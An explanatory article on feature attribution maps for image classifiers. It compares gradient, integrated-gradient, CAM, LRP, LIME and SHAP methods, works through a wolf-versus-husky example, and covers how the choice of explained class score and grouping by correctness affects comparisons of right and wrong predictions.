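# Feature attribution by predicted class and by correctness in image classifiers

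## Attribution maps, class scores and the four outcomes being compared

Feature attribution techniques estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a machine-learning model's output. An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list. For a classifier, these techniques produce an attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap. The map is an array of scores, one per pixel or region, and is usually shown as a coloured overlay on the image. Interest in such maps grew after 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won the ImageNet object-recognition contest by a wide margin. Bau explains in *Salience Maps* (2024) that networks of this kind run long computations that are hard to follow, on inputs (single pixels) that mean little on their own.

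Each map covers one image. To learn about the classifier, people collect the maps of many images, group them by predicted class and by whether the prediction was correct, and compare the groups. A difference between groups can come from the network, the photographs, or the method that produced the maps, and it is hard to tell which.

### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as about 150,000 numbers. In a convolutional network, the type behind most of the work described here, small filters slide over the image and produce feature maps, which are grids recording where a pattern occurs and how strongly. Later layers combine these into more complex patterns, and the last layer computes one number per class. That number is the class score, or logit, written $s_k(x)$ for class $k$ and image $x$. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores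 into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{s_k(x)}}{\sum_m e^{s_m(x)}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the highest score, and the true class is the one on the image's label.

Suppose a network that classifies images as wolf or husky gives a photograph a wolf score of 2 and a husky score of 1. The probability of wolf is then 0.73, the same as it would be with scores of 5 and 4, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The probability of wolf can therefore rise because the wolf score went up or because the husky score went down. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave this as their reason for using the score rather than the probability when they synthesised images typical of a class.

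The explained output is the quantity a map is computed for. It can be a class score, a probability, the difference between two scores, or the loss (the penalty for a wrong answer that training tries to reduce), and these give different maps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, includes naming the explained output in the first item of its reporting checklist.

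### How the main methods compute a map

Write $A_k(x)$ for the attribution map of image $x$ when the explained output is $k$. The oldest recipe for a neural network is the input gradient. Simonyan and colleagues took the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which needs a single backward pass through the network:

$$A_k(x)_i=\left|\frac{\partial s_k(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

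The map has its largest values at the pixels where a tiny change would move the class score most. Taking the absolute value removes the direction of the effect, though some later users keep the sign.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compares the image with a baseline $x'$ that stands for "nothing there", often an all-black image. The method fades the baseline into the image in small steps and adds up the gradients along the way:

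$$A_k(x)_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial s_k\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The map's entries add up to $s_k(x)-s_k(x')$, a property called completeness. The map therefore divides the difference between the image's score and the baseline's among the pixels.

Class activation maps work on the last set of feature maps instead of the pixels. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks that pool each feature map $F_j$ into one number and then compute each class score as a weighted sum of those numbers. The same weights, applied before the pooling, give a map over positions $(u,v)$:

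$$A_k(x)_{u,v}=\sum_j w_j^k F_j(u,v)$$

The map's values sum to the class score, apart from a constant term. The map shows where in the image the score came from, but only at low resolution. In two of the three main networks it was a 14 by 14 grid, which was then enlarged to the size of the photograph.

Few networks have that exact design. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea to other convolutional networks by replacing the weight $w_j^k$ with the gradient of the class score with respect to $F_j$, averaged over positions. It then applied $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which sets negative values to zero, so a Grad-CAM map shows regions that support the class but not regions that count against it.

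Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and hands it back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. In the simplest rule that Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) give in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, a unit $j$ with relevance $R_j$ passes to each unit $i$ below it a share proportional to what $i$ had fed into it:

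$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hj}}\,R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activity of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection. The total relevance stays the same at every layer, so the pixel relevances add up to the class score. Positive relevance is evidence for the class and negative relevance is evidence against it.

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered one part of the image at a time and observed the classifier's output. The map entry at position $i$ is the drop in score, $s_k(x)-s_k(x^{(i)})$, where $x^{(i)}$ is the image with a grey square covering that position. Bau points out two drawbacks: the size, shape and colour of the patch are arbitrary, and one map takes hundreds of runs of the network.

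LIME also covers parts of the image, but many at once. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) divided an image into superpixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels), greyed out random subsets of them, and recorded the probability of one class for each altered copy. They then fitted a simple linear model, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Each superpixel's coefficient estimates how much its presence raises the probability of that class in images close to the original.

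SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value, a 1953 rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players here are the $d$ parts of the image, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the parts in the set $S$ are present and reference values fill in the rest:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

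This is the change in output when part $i$ is added, averaged over every order in which the parts can be added. The contributions sum to the difference between the full image's output and the reference output. An exact calculation needs $2^d$ evaluations, which Sarpong and Commey consider infeasible beyond about 20 parts, so in practice people approximate it.

### What would change the score, and what made it up

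Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish between the methods in this list by the question each can be used to answer. One can use a gradient to find out "what makes this image more/less a car?" and a method that splits up the score, such as LRP, to find out "what makes this image a car?"

Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the gradient and integrated gradients assign different values to the same input, and both values are correct. The network has one input and the output $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0 because a small change in the input would not change the output. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives the input the full credit of 1 because the output at the baseline is 0.

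Occlusion and LIME, like the gradient, measure how the score changes when the image changes, but they remove whole patches, while the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change. Integrated gradients, class activation maps, LRP and SHAP show how much each part of the image contributes to the score. Grad-CAM falls between the two groups. On the networks Zhou and colleagues used, it gives their class activation map with the negative values set to zero. On other networks, its values don't add up to the score.

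The distinction between gradients and contributions matters when comparing groups. In a linear classifier with $s_k(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i$, the gradient is $w_i$ for every image, so right and wrong predictions have identical gradient maps however different the photographs are. The contributions $w_i x_i$ vary from image to image. Deep networks aren't linear and their gradients vary too, but the example is a reason to be careful with a finding of "no difference" that rests on gradient maps alone.

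The way a score is split among inputs depends on the starting point, or baseline. For the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$, Sarpong and Commey show that integrated gradients gives each input one half when the baseline is $(0,0)$, and gives everything to $x_2$ when the baseline is $(1,0)$. A pixel that matches the baseline gets exactly zero, because the factor $x_i-x'_i$ is zero. With a black baseline, a husky's pure black fur would therefore get no attribution even if the network relied on it. Methods also disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Anyone comparing groups therefore has to use the same method and settings for all of them.

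### Four outcomes for one class

Take an invented test set of 100 wolves and 100 huskies.

| True class | Called wolf | Called husky |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 80 | 20 |
| Husky | 30 | 70 |

For the class "wolf", the 80 wolves called wolf are correct detections (true positives), the 30 huskies called wolf are false alarms (false positives), the 20 wolves called husky are misses (false negatives), and the 70 huskies called husky are correct rejections (true negatives). The names depend on the class under study, so the 30 false alarms for "wolf" are misses for "husky".

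This mirroring holds only with two classes. In a network with a thousand classes, the false alarms for "wolf" may come from dozens of true classes, and the misses may be spread over dozens of predicted classes. If the network labels a sports car "toaster", the prediction is wrong but still counts as a correct rejection for "wolf", because the image isn't of a wolf and the network didn't label it as one.

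### Which output, and which images

People who describe maps as "conditioned on wolf" may mean that they explained the wolf score, or that they used only images the network called wolf, or that they used only real wolves. The general formula for a group summary keeps the choice of output apart from the choice of images. For a group $G$ containing $|G|$ images,

$$\bar A_k(G)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x\in G}A_k(x)$$

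where $k$ is the explained output and $G$ is the set of images.

Changing $k$ alone can change the map a great deal. Zhou and colleagues found that, for one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the rounded top and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part. Changing $G$ alone instead compares, for instance, the wolf score on the 80 correct detections with the wolf score on the 30 false alarms.

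Researchers can easily change both the images and the output being explained without noticing. They commonly explain whichever class scored highest on each image, as Simonyan and colleagues did in their published examples. If a researcher does this when comparing the 80 detected wolves with the 20 missed ones, the comparison is between maps for the wolf score and maps for the husky score, and any difference may come from the output, the images or both. The choice of which output to explain for a wrong prediction needs a separate justification.

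The formula also applies to groups that mix outcomes. The summary for all 110 images called wolf is $\tfrac{80}{110}$ of the summary for correct detections plus $\tfrac{30}{110}$ of the summary for false alarms, so it will mostly resemble the correct detections. If the maps keep their signs, a region that supports "wolf" in half the images and opposes it in the other half can average to zero, which cannot happen with absolute values.

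When the entries of $A_k(x)$ are pixels, $\bar A_k(G)$ is the mean map. This map is meaningful for aligned images, such as brain scans registered to a common template, but not for ordinary photographs, where the same pixel may show an ear in one picture and sky in the next.

### Why anyone makes the split

One reason is to find shortcuts, which are features that appear with a class in the training images but have nothing to do with it. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other images, it predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed 27 graduate students ten predictions, eight of them correct. The two errors were a wolf without snow classified as a husky and a husky in snow classified as a wolf. Before seeing any maps, 10 of the 27 students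 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing the maps, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The flaw was extreme, though, and the students saw maps for all ten predictions, so the experiment supports looking at maps more than it supports splitting them by correctness.

The split should help in a case like this because a shortcut also produces correct answers. If snow contributes heavily to the wolf score in both correct detections and false alarms, the network probably relies on snow in general. If it does so only in the false alarms, the errors may come from an unusual set of husky photographs.

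Selvaraju and colleagues tested a suspicion of this sort by changing the training data. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using the top 250 image-search results for each, and it reached 82% accuracy on their test set. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network misclassified several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. Men appeared in 78% of the doctor images, and women appeared in 93% of the nurse images. They added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of images per class the same, and the retrained network reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set. This improvement is better evidence than the maps alone, because retraining tests the suspicion against the network's behaviour.

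Another reason is to learn why errors happen when no shortcut is involved. Selvaraju and colleagues mapped misclassified ImageNet photographs for both the correct and the predicted class, and concluded that some of the errors came from ambiguity in the ImageNet task itself. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a photograph of an acoustic guitar to which a network had assigned a probability of 0.32 for "electric guitar" and 0.24 for "acoustic guitar". The superpixels behind "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which could reasonably be mistaken for an electric guitar's. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, point out that such a map doesn't show where in the training data the network picked up the feature.

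The most ambitious use is to warn of errors while a classifier is in service. No labels exist at that point, so one can only check whether a new image's map looks more like those of past errors or past successes. This works only if the two groups of maps differ. Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* has a discouraging example in which a network classified an octopus as an eel with 70% probability, yet a smoothed gradient map highlighted mostly the octopus.

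## Choosing which class score to explain when the prediction is wrong

When a classifier labels an image correctly, the predicted class is also the true class, so there is one obvious score to explain. When it is wrong, one can explain the predicted-class score, the true-class score, the margin between them, a probability, or the loss. These outputs can give quite different attribution maps for the same image.

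### Three maps of one error

Suppose a network classifies a photograph of a husky in snow as a wolf, and each class score is the sum of contributions from three regions of the image.

| Region | Wolf score | Husky score | Margin (wolf minus husky) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 3 | 0.5 | +2.5 |
| Face | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Body | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 8 | 7 | +1 |

The predicted-class map shows what supported "wolf", and the true-class map shows what supported "husky". Both maps peak on the face, but the face favoured husky by 1 and the body favoured husky by 0.5, while the snow favoured wolf by 2.5. Without the snow, husky would have won by 6.5 to 5. Anyone looking at these two maps would probably conclude, wrongly, that the network had mixed up the faces.

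The margin map explains why the network chose wolf over husky. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes this question, "Why P, rather than Q?", from the "Why P?" that most attribution methods address. Contrastive concept importance applies the same idea to a network's internal features instead of the input pixels.

The true-class map is still useful alongside the margin. In the example, the husky's face contributed 5 to the husky score, so the network recognised the dog well enough, but the snow outweighed it. If the true-class map had been close to zero everywhere, the network would have failed to recognise the husky, and the remedy would probably be different.

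For integrated gradients, SHAP and gradients that keep their signs, the margin map is one class's map minus the other's. The subtraction has to come before any other processing. If a pixel's gradient is 2 for wolf and −2 for husky, the margin gradient is 4, but the difference between the absolute values is 0. Grad-CAM's ReLU causes a similar loss because it makes a region that counts against husky look like one with no effect on husky. Even rescaling each map to a maximum of 1 for display changes the margin map in the example from (2.5, −1, −0.5) to (0.65, 0, −0.05), so the face no longer seems to favour husky.

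A method that alters the image must also explain the same class throughout. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026), which applies Shapley values to image classifiers, fixes the target class for every masked copy, whatever label the network gives that copy. In the example, covering the snow lowers the wolf score from 8 to 5 and makes husky the top class, with a score of 6.5. Tracking the highest score would show a drop of 1.5 instead of 3, and so attribute only half as much to the snow.

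### A shift that only single-score maps pick up

If the same network added 6 to every class score whenever it detected snow, the snow would contribute 9 to the wolf score and 6.5 to the husky score, and both single-class maps would peak on the snow. The softmax probabilities and the margin map wouldn't change, because both depend only on differences between scores.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a real network altered to add the same amount, computed from one of its late layers, to every class score. For a photograph containing a soccer ball, the alteration badly distorted the Grad-CAM map computed from the class score but did not change the map computed from the probability.

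That tampering was deliberate, but ordinary training also leaves the shift undetermined. Oh and Noh's *Beyond Softmax* lists it as one of two distortions that most class-activation-type maps inherit from softmax classifiers. If the shift depends on something more common in one group of photographs, the groups' single-class maps will differ even if the network chooses between the classes in the same way in both.

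The margin also has a drawback, because it needs a rival class. On a correct prediction, "predicted minus true" is zero everywhere. With two classes, one can use wolf minus husky for all four outcomes. With a thousand classes, a natural choice is the predicted class minus the runner-up, but on an error the runner-up may be a second wrong class. If a network classifies a wolf as a husky and ranks malamute second, the runner-up margin explains why husky scored higher than malamute and leaves out the wolf score.

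### How the loss and the probability change the strength of a map

The gradient of the loss shows which pixels, if they changed slightly, would most change the penalty for the network's answer. For the usual cross-entropy loss and true class $t$,

$$L=-\ln p_t=-s_t+\ln\sum_m e^{s_m}$$

The derivative of the logarithm of the sum with respect to $s_j$ is $p_j$, and the term $-s_t$ adds $-1$ when $j$ is the true class. The chain rule then gives

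$$\nabla L=\sum_j\big(p_j-\mathbf{1}[j=t]\big)\,\nabla s_j$$

where $\mathbf{1}[j=t]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. With only two classes, call the other one $o$. Its probability is $1-p_t$, so

$$\nabla L=(1-p_t)\,\nabla(s_o-s_t)$$

The loss gradient is therefore the margin gradient multiplied by $1-p_t$. This factor is above 0.5 on every error, because the true class's probability $p_t is below 0.5, and below 0.5 on every correct prediction. It is 0.73 for the husky in snow, where $p_t$ is 0.27, and 0.05 for a husky that the network recognises with 95% probability. If the two photographs had identical margin gradients, the loss map of the error would still be almost 15 times as strong.

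With more than two classes, the loss gradient is a weighted sum of margin gradients, one for each wrong class, and the weights add up to $1-p_t$. This factor still exceeds 0.5 on every error, because the true class must have a probability below 0.5 if another class has a higher one. It can also exceed 0.5 on a correct prediction, when the network spreads its probability over many classes. The same factor also appears in gradients with respect to the network's parameters, as in parameter saliency.

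The probability has a similar factor. With two classes, $p_k$ depends only on the margin $s_k-s_m$, and

$$\nabla p_k=p_k(1-p_k)\,\nabla(s_k-s_m)$$

The factor is largest, at 0.25, when the predicted probability is 50%. It is 0.20 for the husky in snow, 0.05 at a probability of 95%, and 0.01 at 99%. It depends on the probability and not on whether the prediction is correct, so an error made with 99% probability gets as faint a map as a correct prediction at the same probability. But networks tend to assign lower probabilities to their wrong predictions, so errors will usually have stronger maps on average.

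If the scores in the example are linear in the inputs, one can multiply each gradient by its input and compare the maps for all five outputs:

| Explained output | Snow | Face | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted-class score (wolf) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| True-class score (husky) | 0.5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Margin (wolf minus husky) | 2.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Probability of wolf | 0.49 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Loss | 1.83 | −0.73 | −0.37 |

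Attributions for the margin, the probability and the loss show the same pattern at different strengths, so an investigator using any of them would have found the snow.

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, derived the version for many classes. Let $E_k$ be the Grad-CAM map for the score of class $k$, before the ReLU. The map for the probability of class $c$ is then

$$E_c^{\text{prob}}=p_c\sum_{k\neq c}p_k\,(E_c-E_k)$$

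Each competing class's map is weighted by that class's probability, so the most probable competitors have the most influence. When the predicted class has a probability near 1, every $p_k$ in the sum is close to zero and the probability map vanishes. Cai shows a photograph that ResNet-18 classified as "axolotl" with a probability above $1-10^{-15}$. The class-score map highlighted the animal, but the probability map did not.

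A variant of layer-wise relevance propagation behaves the same way. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) starts the backward pass from the gradient of the probability instead of from the class score. If the picture contains two objects, the method subtracts more relevance for the second object's class than for classes that aren't present.

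Cai's solution is to explain the sum of the class score and the log-probability, so that the map does not vanish when the network is certain. The map is then $E_c+\sum_{k\neq c}p_k(E_c-E_k)$. For the husky in snow, it gives about 3.7 for both the snow and the face, so it only partly reveals the cause. This is a sensible choice for a single image, but it complicates comparisons between groups. The map is close to a single-class map for confident predictions but includes much more of the margin for uncertain ones, so the two groups' maps would show somewhat different quantities.

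Methods that divide up the output, like integrated gradients, can have the opposite size effect, with stronger maps for correct predictions than for errors. Suppose the baseline image gives each of two classes a probability of 0.5. The integrated-gradients map for the predicted class's probability then sums to 0.23 when the model predicts the wrong class with probability 0.73, and to 0.45 when it predicts the right class with probability 0.95.

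The loss gradient is scaled by one minus the true-class probability, and this factor alone can make maps differ in strength between right and wrong predictions. It can also distort the average within a group. In an average of loss gradients over correct predictions, a photograph with a true-class probability of 0.6 gets 40 times the weight of one at 0.99, so the average mostly describes the least certain images. With two classes, dividing each gradient map by the sum of its absolute values removes the factor exactly. With more classes, the mix of rivals also changes from image to image, so it's simpler to explain one fixed margin throughout.

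### Cai's argument for the predicted class

Earlier evaluations of class activation methods often explained the true class or left out misclassified images. Cai argues for explaining the predicted class on every image. In practice, people often have only the prediction. If the purpose is to judge an attribution method, explaining the true class also mixes the method's quality with the network's accuracy, since on a misclassified image the method has to find evidence for a class the network did not predict.

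Cai's example is a tiger shark that ResNet-18 labelled a hammerhead. The map for "hammerhead" highlighted the shark's tail, while maps of correctly recognised sharks covered the whole body. Cai suggests a user could infer that the model made the mistake because the tail resembled a hammerhead's.

The argument is convincing for comparing attribution methods, and there is no alternative when labels are missing. It is weaker for diagnosing an error whose true class is known. In the snow example, the predicted-class map highlights the face, which was evidence against the error. The shark map doesn't contradict this, because Cai made it with the combined output, which already subtracts some of the evidence for rival classes. Cai also didn't test whether changing the tail would have changed the prediction.

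### Maps that hardly change with the class

All of this assumes that a method gives different maps for different classes when the network uses different evidence for them, which some methods don't do reliably. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, applied layer-wise relevance propagation to a photograph of a zebra and an African elephant. The maps for the two classes were the same, and each showed both animals. A contrastive version, which takes the other classes into account, separated the two animals.

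Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested statistically whether an attribution method produces different maps for different classes. For each image, they computed one map for the network's top class and another for its second choice, then measured the overlap between the highest-valued 5% of pixels in each. A method passed if its median overlap was significantly below 50% under a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences and doesn't assume a bell curve.

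They sampled 1,000 validation images for each network and dataset and kept the ones that the network had classified correctly. The networks were ConvNeXt-Large, ResNet-50, VGG-19 and DenseNet-201, all convolutional. Besides Grad-CAM they tested four relatives that weight the feature maps differently. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, for example, do so by rerunning the network instead of using gradients. The sixth method, CASE, is their own. For networks trained on ImageNet, the results were:

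| Method | ConvNeXt | ResNet | VGG | DenseNet, last convolution | DenseNet, last normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| Score-CAM | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Ablation-CAM | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| LayerCAM | pass | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| CASE | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

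The two DenseNet columns come from the same network and differ only in which layer supplied the feature maps. Williamson and colleagues attribute the good results at the last convolution to sparse, selective features, with fewer than 20 active per class on average. But in the standard DenseNet-201 design, that convolution produces only 32 of the 1,920 feature maps that reach the classifier. The maps may be distinct because they cover a small part of the evidence.

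The 50% threshold is lenient, since two random sets of 5% of the pixels would share about 5%. But a large overlap doesn't always mean the method is flawed. In the snow example, the wolf and husky maps both peak on the face, and both are correct. A network's top two classes are often similar, such as two kinds of shark, and the network may well use the same region for both. The test can't distinguish this case from a method that ignores the class.

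CASE changes how Grad-CAM weights the feature maps. It looks up the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target class $u$, and averages the gradients of their scores into a vector $r$. From the target's gradient $g$ it then removes the part that points in the same direction as $r$:

$$g_{\text{new}}=g-c\,r,\qquad c=\frac{g\cdot r}{r\cdot r}$$

With the contributions from the snow example in place of the gradients, and husky as the only rival, the result is about (2.6, −0.2, −0.3). Only the snow supports wolf, as in the margin map.

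Williamson and colleagues also covered the top 5% of pixels and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell. CASE did about as well as the other methods on ResNet and DenseNet. On VGG, LayerCAM and Score-CAM produced significantly larger average drops (0.154 and 0.147) than CASE (0.132). Removing evidence shared by two classes also lowers confidence, so the regions that distinguish the classes aren't necessarily the ones whose removal lowers it most.

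People also have trouble telling the maps apart. Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, showed participants an animal photograph with maps for the network's top four classes and asked which map belonged to the true class. Guessing would give 25%. Participants were right 43.9% of the time with Grad-CAM, 31.7% with plain gradients and 22.2% with integrated gradients. In a second survey, participants saw misclassified photographs with the predicted-class and true-class maps side by side, and rated how well the maps justified the mistake. All nine methods averaged between 3.1 and 3.4 on a five-point scale, close to "neither agree nor disagree". Each survey had only 20 to 25 respondents.

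Similar maps for right and wrong predictions are weak evidence that the network used similar features, because the method might have produced similar maps even if the features differed. Williamson and colleagues tested only correctly classified images, so it's unknown whether the maps overlap more or less on misclassified ones.

### Combining maps across classes

Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps*, make the classes compete at every pixel. Their procedure works on top of an existing gradient-based method:

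1. Compute a map $H_c$ for each class $c$ in a chosen set $K$.
2. At each pixel, apply a softmax across the classes, which gives each class a share $M_c=e^{H_c/0.1}/\sum_{k\in K}e^{H_k/0.1}$.
3. Multiply $H_c$ by $M_c$, and set the pixel to zero unless $M_c$ exceeds an equal share, $1/|K|$, by at least 0.01.

Dividing by 0.1 makes the competition nearly winner-takes-all. With wolf and husky as the set, the wolf map for the example becomes (3, 0, 0), which leaves only the snow. Unlike the margin map, it doesn't show that the face and body counted against wolf.

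The result depends heavily on the set of classes. Walter and colleagues suggest using a predefined set, the few most probable classes plus the least probable one, or only the most and least probable classes. Suppose the least probable class is "toaster" and no region contributes to it. If the set contains only wolf and toaster, every region contributes more to wolf, so the map goes back to (3, 4, 1), with its peak on the face. The set has to include the true class for the map to explain an error.

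Walter and colleagues evaluated the procedure mainly with the grid pointing game. The game combines images of different classes into a grid and measures, for each class, the share of positive attribution that falls in that class's cell (*How to Probe*, 2025). They used 12,500 two-by-two grids of ImageNet photographs, where evenly spread attribution would score 0.25. On ResNet-50, the score rose from 0.72 to 0.91 for Grad-CAM, from 0.42 to 0.58 for integrated gradients, and from 0.35 to 0.89 for guided backpropagation, a gradient variant that passes back only positive signals.

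The gains were smaller on a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches) and even smaller on ordinary scenes with several objects. The maps also covered less of each object. In a test that starts from a blurred image and restores the highlighted pixels first, scores rose by 0.01 or 0.02 on ResNet-50 and stayed level or fell on the transformer.

In a grid, the evidence for each class should fall in that class's cell. For a misclassified husky, which is a single object with two candidate labels, nobody knows in advance where the evidence for each label should be. Two examples in the paper are closer to the husky case. On one photograph, guided backpropagation gave almost identical maps for "coffee mug" and "beer glass", while the combined version highlighted the handle for the mug and the shape of the cup for the glass. On a photograph of a cougar, covering the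 regions that guided backpropagation highlighted for either "cougar" or "lynx" reduced the probability of cougar from 0.99 to 0. With the combined version, covering the lynx regions reduced it only to 0.88.

The 2026 revision, *Hidden in Plain Sight*, extends the evaluation to 18 attribution methods and 7 architectures, with improvements of up to a factor of two. It identifies explaining class scores as a main cause of unspecific maps. That agrees with the snow example, but not every test counts as support. The *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) points out that an earlier method, which back-propagates from the probability, was bound to do better than the same method applied to the class score, because its developers had measured success by changes in the probability.

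### Correcting the error and comparing the features

Another way to bring in the true class is to change the network's features until the prediction is right, then see what had to change. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) does this for bird species and dog breeds, where standard maps tend to highlight the whole animal whether the prediction is right or wrong. One example is a Laysan albatross that a network misclassified as a frigatebird.

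The method first weakens the features around each position in the last convolutional layer's feature grid, one position at a time, and records how much the network's prediction drops. This drop gives each position a contribution score $s$. The score is a rough substitute for the Shapley value, because it compares the full grid with one altered copy per position instead of averaging over all combinations. The method then replaces the feature at the highest-scoring position with one from a set of 20 correctly classified images, choosing a replacement that resembles the original and raises the probability of the correct class. It repeats this until the prediction is correct or 100 rounds have passed.

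Let $h^{(0)}$ be the features before the correction and $h^*$ the features after it, with contributions $s^{(0)}$ and $s^*$. Two maps summarise the change:

$$M_{\text{error}}=s^{(0)}\,\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(h^{(0)}-h^*)}{\sum\mathrm{ReLU}(h^{(0)}-h^*)}\qquad M_{\text{correct}}=s^*\,\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(h^*-h^{(0)})}{\sum\mathrm{ReLU}(h^*-h^{(0)})}$$

$M_{\text{error}}$ shows where the correction weakened features that had contributed to the mistake, and $M_{\text{correct}}$ shows where it strengthened features that support the right answer. (Zhang and colleagues call these the invariant and the dominant features.)

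Unlike an ordinary map, this method changes the network's prediction, which shows that the replacements are enough to correct it. That doesn't prove that the replaced features caused the error. The method searches for replacements that favour the true class, so pasting in strong albatross features might fix the prediction even at a position that had little to do with the mistake. Requiring the replacement to resemble the original limits this but doesn't rule it out. Mixing features from different photographs may also produce a combination that no real photograph would.

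The choice of output also affects how this method ranks regions. In the snow example, the face would rank first by contribution to the wolf score, but the snow would rank first by the drop in the probability of wolf, because removing the snow lowers that probability from 0.73 to 0.18, while removing the face raises it to 0.88.

### When the evidence is missing from the image

A miss can be harder to explain than a false alarm, because the cause may be something missing from the image. Suppose the same network is given an image of a wolf on grass. The face contributes 5 to both scores, the body contributes 1 to wolf and 1.5 to husky, and the grass contributes nothing to wolf and 0.5 to husky. Husky wins by 7 to 6. The margin map accurately shows a slight advantage for husky on the grass and the body, but it doesn't show the main cause, which is the absence of snow. With snow in the background,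 the wolf score would have been 9 and the network would have been right.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) tested attribution methods on networks by controlling which image features could predict the label. They randomly reassigned the labels on photographs of two bird species, so that nothing about the birds could predict them. They then altered every image in the positive class only, for instance by adding a watermark, so a network could achieve high accuracy only by detecting the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. For those 70, nearly all the attribution should have fallen in the region that was altered in positive images or would have been altered in negative ones.

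None of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution in the right region when that region covered 40% of the image. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou, Booth and colleagues think the network probably detects the watermark and predicts the negative class when there is none, which leaves no particular place to highlight. Methods like LIME have a further problem because they can hide an existing watermark but can't add a missing one. The researchers warn that maps may therefore mislead people about the reasons for a negative prediction.

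They also point out that an evaluator can make the opposite mistake. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A network could recognise the negative class by the empty top edge, and a map that highlighted that edge would be right. An evaluator who expected the map to highlight the bottom watermark would mark it wrong.

Changing the reference image can reveal the effect of some missing evidence. If a method compares the wolf on grass with the same wolf on snow, instead of with a black image, the background contributes −3 to the wolf score. But one has to suspect already that the snow matters to choose that reference. Comparing detected wolves with missed ones can raise that suspicion. If the background contributes about 3 to the wolf score in most detected wolves and about 0 in most missed ones, the difference suggests that the background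 matters, even though no single map of a missed wolf does. This works only if the method explains the wolf score, or a fixed margin that includes it, in both groups.

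## Forming the groups and comparing them fairly

Comparing detected wolves with missed ones keeps the true class fixed. Every photograph shows a wolf, and only the network's answer varies. One can also keep the predicted class fixed, and compare the wolves that the network called wolf with the huskies that it called wolf. In the invented test set of 100 wolves and 100 huskies, the two comparisons are:

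| Held fixed | Right predictions | Wrong predictions | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| True class (wolf) | 80 wolves called wolf | 20 wolves called husky | Why does the network miss some wolves? |
| Predicted class (wolf) | 80 wolves called wolf | 30 huskies called wolf | When the network answers "wolf", how do its mistakes differ from its correct answers? |

Both rows use the same 80 correct detections, but their wrong predictions share no photographs, so a finding from one comparison may not hold in the other. Barlow, a tool that searches for internal features associated with errors, supports both groupings.

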